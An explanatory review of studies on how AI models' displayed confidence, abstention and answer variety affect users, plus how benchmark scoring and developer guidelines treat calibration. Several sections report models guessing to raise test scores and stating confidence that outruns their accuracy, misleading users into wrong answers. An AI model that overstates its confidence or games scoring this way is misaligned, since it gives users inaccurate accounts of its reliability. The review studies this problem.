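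A model's displayed confidence also affects how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI system displayed, regardless of how accurate the participants were. Immediate feedback on their decisions weakened the effect. An overconfident model could therefore make its users overconfident, especially when they rarely find out whether their decisions were right.

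Asking people how much they trust a model can miss the effects of showing uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares displays that mark uncertainty for each token, for each relation between items, or for the whole output. Participants were about as confident in the model's answers with any of these displays as they were when shown no uncertainty. But with token-level marking they agreed with the model more often, and they were more confident in their own final answers than with relation-level marking.

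### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A fluent wrong answer can remove people's doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could consult a model declined 6%. In a replication where the model's answers came from a stored set of wrong ones, the figures were 44% and 3%.

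The researchers chose these questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Three newer models often answered most of them correctly. The experiments therefore show how people respond when AI misleads them, not how often it does so.

In the experiment that measured confidence, participants without AI were close to calibrated on average, reporting 30% confidence and answering 28% of the questions correctly. With access to AI, they reported 76% confidence and answered 10% correctly.

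Financial incentives helped only a little. In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither earned nor lost money when they declined to answer. They saw a reminder of the gains and losses before every question. They declined 41% of the questions without AI and 8% with it. If the accuracy figures count all six questions, people without AI answered 32% wrong and lost an average of half a cent per question, while people with AI answered 76% wrong and lost an average of 6 cents.

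The advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. When it appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to trust its answers about a film too. The evidence that people fail to notice when a model is unlikely to know the answer is stronger than the evidence that they are foolish to consult one.

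The experiments show how much harm a confident error can do. They didn't test whether uncertainty labels or competing answers would reduce that harm, as IBM Think points out in an article based on an interview with Capraro.

### Competing answers and clarifying questions

Seeing different answers can make people less confident. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions about income, repeat offending and dating, then saw advice from several AI systems and could revise their predictions. When the systems agreed, average confidence rose on all three tasks, for example from 3.90 to 4.41 on income. When at least one system dissented, average confidence fell on all three, for example from 3.47 to 3.26 on income. A drop in confidence helps only if it is larger when people are wrong, so this result alone doesn't show that dissent improves decisions.

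The rise in confidence after unanimous advice is a particular problem when a model has lost its variety. If a model gives one answer to a question 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, five responses will all agree 9% of the time. If training has sharpened the split to 98–2, all five will agree 90% of the time. A user who asks five times would then see unanimous answers far more often, although the model had learned nothing new about the question.

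When a question is ambiguous, a model can ask what the user means. For example, it could ask which month of 1920 the user means before naming the Canadian prime minister. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that such clarifying questions made people more confident about using the model's reply unchanged. Average confidence rose from 69.8 to 78.1 for correct replies and from 56.8 to 63.1 for faulty ones.

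Participants who got clarifying questions agreed with faulty replies 60% of the time when the fault was closely related to the subject of the question, and 43% of the time when it wasn't. People may assume that a model has correctly handled whatever it asked about. A clarifying question can therefore resolve an ambiguity but also make users check that part of the reply less carefully.

Quick, complete and decisive answers can also hinder learning, even when students find them more pleasant. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared a standard chatbot with three versions meant to make people think harder, through guided hints, contrastive learning or explanations from a "future self". Among 85 participants, those with the standard chatbot felt that they understood the material well but learned the least.

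### When the model declines

A model that declines some questions can change how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight financial decisions by each of 455 people, on matters such as credit cards and retirement plans. Participants chose an option, read the AI system's advice and could then change their choice. For one group, the system gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. The researchers counted how often people switched to the recommended option on the last two decisions, where everyone got advice.

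Among the 115 participants who rated their own financial skill highest, switching was more common after abstention (53.3%) than without it (38.2%). Among the others, it was less common after abstention (68.1%) than without it (73.4%), though this difference could be due to chance. The two effects differed statistically significantly (p = 0.016). Weighted by group size, they almost exactly cancel out, so the average across all participants would show almost no effect.

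The advice was always sound and the system withheld it at random, so the self-rated experts weren't responding to better advice. But the abstaining group had read in the instructions that the system would advise when its input was useful, which gave them a reason to take the remaining advice more seriously. On two decisions, the system also recommended that the comparison group pick a particular good option even if they had already chosen another good one. This was worse than no advice, and may explain some of the experts' reluctance.

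Random abstention also leaves out the main benefit of abstention, which is that a model can spare users some errors by declining when it is likely to be wrong. This could outweigh a small drop in how often less confident users follow its advice. But users then get no help with the hardest questions, where they may need it most.

### Points for guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that this encourages models to guess. A model with a 20% chance of being right on each of 100 questions would score 20 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know".

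If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guesses score 20 − 80 = −60 points, so declining is better. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above 50%. With a penalty of $c$ points, the threshold is $c/(1+c)$, so a model should answer only above 75% confidence if an error loses three points, and only above 90% if it loses nine.

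The choice of scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose both have a 90% chance of being right on the same 60 of 100 questions and a 20% chance on the other 40. One answers every question, and the other declines whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. The table gives their average results.

| | Answers everything | Declines below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 62 | 54 |
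| Wrong answers | 38 | 6 |
| Declined | 0 | 40 |
| Score with no penalty | 62 | 54 |
| Score with a one-point penalty | 24 | 48 |
| Score with a three-point penalty | −52 | 36 |

The cautious model loses eight points of accuracy on the usual test, all from lucky guesses, but it also gives 32 fewer wrong answers.

A model that answers everything and states its confidence avoids this loss. It still gets 62 right, and a user who wants only reliable answers can ignore those with 20% confidence. Sampling answers in proportion to their probability would lower accuracy, but a model can state its confidence without doing this. Training a model to state its confidence can still lower its accuracy, as it did in some RLCR experiments.

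Users differ in how much risk of error they will accept, so no single penalty for wrong answers suits every purpose. A test that penalizes wrong answers should therefore state the penalty so that a model can adjust to it. However, the model that Wu and colleagues trained with thresholds in the prompt hardly adjusted.

The argument about tests concerns incentives, and no experiment has shown that new benchmark scoring rules would change how companies train models. The training experiments do support the underlying mechanism, because models rewarded only for correctness were worse calibrated than models trained with RLCR.

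### Stated aims and reported results

Developers ask their models to express doubt. In its constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated about their own confidence. In the first version of its equivalent, the 2024 Model Spec, OpenAI ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

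This order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five outcomes score 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, and the model's answer has probability $p$ of being correct. A confident answer then scores $4p-2$ on average and a hedged one $2p-1$, half as much. The model should always sound confident when $p$ is above 50% and decline when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident error loses 4 points instead of 2, a confident answer scores $6p-4$ on average, and hedging becomes the best choice between 50% and 75%. A developer who wants a model to hedge therefore has to penalise confident errors more heavily than evenly spaced scores do.

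*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the technical reports and model cards for nine releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine included results from dozens of capability and safety tests, but none reported calibration. The researchers describe the review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. A company could also measure calibration without publishing the results, and a report that omits calibration can still cover how often a model declines to answer.

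They argue that developers could start reporting calibration immediately, because most tests already record whether each answer is right and developers would only need to add a confidence score. They consider discrimination, measured by AUROC, less useful than calibration for people deploying a model. But good calibration alone doesn't help users find a model's mistakes, so a useful report would include both measures and the prompt used.

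Independent tests suggest that models still fall short of the stated aims. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that varies only the difficulty of its questions. As the questions got harder, the models' confidence fell too little, although reasoning models did better.

This kind of error would undermine a rule about when to decline. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and declining scores zero. A model that has a 30% chance of being right but puts it at 60% will answer, and lose 0.4 points on average. Better scoring rules and clearer instructions can improve how a model acts on its doubt, but only if it accurately estimates its chance of being right.
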